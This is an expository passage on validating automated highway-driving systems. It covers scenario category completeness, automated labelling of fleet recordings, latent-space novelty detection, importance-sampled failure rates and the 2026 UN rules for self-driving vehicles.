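A learned model can also produce the list of categories. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, use an autoencoder that replaces each latent vector with the closest entry in a learned list, and each entry serves as a category. They trained versions with 64, 128 and 256 entries on three-second highD scenes with up to nine vehicles. The largest version used 253 of its 256 entries.

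They use "completeness" differently from de Gelder and colleagues, to mean that the data include every category. Their method comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. For a single category that makes up a share p of all scenarios, the number of draws needed to see it at least once with 95% confidence is

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

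so a category with a share of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues add one hypothetical unknown category to the known ones and simulate how many scenarios it takes to see them all with 95% confidence:

| Known categories | Unknown one is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

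Their dataset has 14,058 scenarios, which is enough only for the top left case. The required number rises from 3,853 to 29,986 because some of the finer categories are very rare. The formula requires about 29,500 scenarios to cover a category that contains only one of the 9,841 training scenarios, so the version with 128 entries probably has at least one such category. Finer categories contain scenarios that are more alike, but they require more data. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

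The table probably understates the amount of data needed, for two reasons. First, it allows for only one unknown category. If there were 20, each with a 95% chance of appearing, the chance of seeing all of them would be 36%. Second, Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes each make up about a third. Lane changes are much rarer on the road, so a category that makes up 1 in 1,000 of their scenarios may be far rarer in traffic. The simulations are approximate because the intended precision required too many runs to compute.

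### Labeling a fleet's recordings

Checking a fleet's recordings against a list of dangerous situations requires labels for every scene. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automates this labelling for 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from self-driving vehicles. Its list contains 68 types of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path, from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving.

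A mostly automated tool labeled 10,000 of the scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which then labeled the other 80,000. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce the model's labels from latent features that the vehicle's perception software already computes.

On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger vision-language model. F1 is 1 if a labeler finds every conflict and raises no false alarms. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene and the vision-language model took 69.4 seconds, while a person takes 10 to 15 minutes.

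It is unclear how well SCOUT recognizes the rarest types of conflict. The reported averages match the plain average over four broad groups of conflicts, so SCOUT could do badly on a type with few examples without changing them much. False alarms also matter more for rare types. If a conflict occurs in 0.1% of the 90,000 scenes, and a labeler finds all 90 cases but also flags 1% of the other scenes, about nine in ten of the flagged scenes would be wrongly flagged. The fleet would then seem to have far more experience with the conflict than it has. Yildiz and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy but did not report how many of the 68 types the fleet had met often enough.

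### Detecting unfamiliar scenarios

Lists can't contain situations nobody has thought of. Novelty detection is meant to find them. It encodes the known scenarios as latent vectors and flags new scenarios whose vectors lie far from these or in an unusual position. This works only if distances in the latent space reflect the differences that matter, so some researchers train the space to reflect them.

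*Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space* (2021), by Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues, does this for images of road layouts, without any traffic. Training uses three images at a time: an anchor, an image whose lanes connect in the same way, and one whose lanes connect differently. To the usual reconstruction error, it adds

triplet loss = max(α + d_same − d_different, 0)

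where d_same and d_different are the squared latent distances from the anchor to the other two images. With α = 1, d_same = 0.4 and d_different = 0.9, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the different layout is at least 1.4 away.

The researchers then treated highway layouts as known, and rural and inner-city layouts as novel. Their best detector uses the angles between the lines from a point to pairs of known points. These angles vary widely for a point inside a cluster but little for a distant point, because all the known points lie in nearly the same direction from it. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a novel image gets a higher novelty score than a known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector had an AUC of 0.700 when applied directly to the pixels and 0.784 with an ordinary autoencoder that had the same encoder. Adding the triplet loss to the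 autoencoder raised the AUC to 0.956.

*Expert-LaSTS* (Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) adds the ego vehicle's motion. It is trained to place scenarios with the same road layout and route closest together, those with the same layout but a different route further apart, and those with a different layout furthest apart. The data are six-second simulated drives on about 70,000 road sections from OpenStreetMap. The researchers left out one group at a time and measured how well the detector recognized it as novel.

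| Group left out | Raw input | Plain autoencoder | Classifier | Expert-LaSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A road category, such as roundabouts | 0.500 | 0.786 | 0.975 | 0.991 |
| One of 704 road layouts | 0.485 | 0.628 | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| One of 2,330 layouts with a particular route | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.860 | 0.904 |

The plain autoencoder did only slightly better than guessing on single layouts and routes, but neighboring points in its latent space represented motions as similar as those in Expert-LaSTS. An ordinary latent space can therefore place similar drives close together even if its larger distances are a poor guide to whether two scenarios differ in type.

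These results probably overstate how well the method would find truly unknown situations. In the 2021 study, the encoder's training images included rural and inner-city roads, and only the detector treated them as unknown. The later study apparently also trained its encoder on all the groups. Neither model includes other vehicles, so neither could flag an unusual cut-in. A generated scenario can also be novel because it is physically impossible, so it needs to pass the physics checks before testers count it as new coverage.

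### From failure rates to crash rates

Estimating how often a planner would crash on the road requires the real-world probability of each scenario, even if the set includes every kind of cut-in. De Gelder and colleagues object to generators without a known probability distribution because nobody can tell how likely the generated scenarios are.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 generated cut-ins with many more dangerous ones than occur in traffic (all the numbers are invented):

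| Kind of cut-in | Share on the road | Tests | Failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 400 | 0 | 2.475 |
| Tight | 0.9% | 300 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Emergency | 0.1% | 300 | 60 | 0.0033 |

The planner fails 66 of the 1,000 tests, or 6.6%. Importance sampling corrects this rate by weighting each test, here by its kind's share on the road divided by that kind's share of the tests. For emergencies, the weight is 0.001 / 0.3 = 0.0033. The weighted failures add up to 6 × 0.03 + 60 × 0.0033 = 0.38, and dividing by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 0.038%. The unweighted rate is about 170 times too high. De Gelder and colleagues recorded about 4.6 cut-ins per hour, and at that frequency the planner would fail about once in 570 hours.

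Without weights, the failure rate depends on which scenarios the tester chooses. Adding another 300 emergencies with the same share of failures would raise the unweighted rate to 9.7%, while the weighted rate would stay at 0.038%.

Oversampling dangerous cases makes the weighted estimate more precise for those cases, but it leaves fewer tests for ordinary driving. Zero failures in 400 ordinary cut-ins is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Since ordinary cut-ins make up 99% of all cut-ins, they could contribute as much as 0.74 percentage points to the overall failure rate, about 20 times the estimated overall rate. To reduce this upper limit to a tenth of the estimate, the tester would need about 79,000 ordinary cut-ins without a failure.

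The weights are least certain for the rarest cases. If emergencies make up 0.3% of cut-ins instead of 0.1%, the failure rate doubles to 0.078%. At a share of 0.1%, a dataset of 289 cut-ins has a 75% chance of containing no emergency, so it can hardly distinguish the two shares. Weighting cannot correct for scenarios that a generator never produces, for example because of mode collapse. Weak results on rare maneuvers, such as the VAE's jerky cut-throughs, also affect the cases that contribute most of the failures.

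Some generators make the weights easier to calculate than others. A VAE or GAN draws its latent vectors from a known distribution, so a tester who draws from a different one can calculate the ratio between the two. The result is correct if the original distribution reproduces real frequencies. Holes and mode collapse undermine that assumption. Guidance in a diffusion model and training with rewards change the distribution in ways that are hard to calculate.

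De Gelder and colleagues' generator has an explicit probability distribution, which they say existing importance-sampling methods can use. But it builds each new scenario close to a recorded one, so its probabilities for scenarios more extreme than the recordings mostly reflect how much noise it adds.

### What the rules require

The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first of the two texts is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to put into their own law. The second is a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. It will apply to all parties to the underlying agreement except those that object or opt out, according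 to a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026).

Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must conduct "credible testing" and provide structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation requires simulation, track tests, real-world tests, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

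*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley on the March draft, describes the draft's approach as one of "safety assurance" rather than explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its scenarios are sufficient, and it can use a coverage measure as part of that argument.

A proposal from June 10, 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. If a learned scenario generator counts as part of the toolchain, the limitations would presumably include the kinds of driving missing from its training data. Guidance on judging the credibility of simulations was due at a UN working group's session in mid-September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

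The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers four uses of fully automated vehicles, prescribes a minimum set of scenarios. Two ISO standards provide a common vocabulary. ISO 34503 (2023) classifies the conditions a system is designed for, and ISO 34504 (2024) lists tags for categorizing scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using these tags in their coverage measure, but they leave the question of how high coverage should be to future research.
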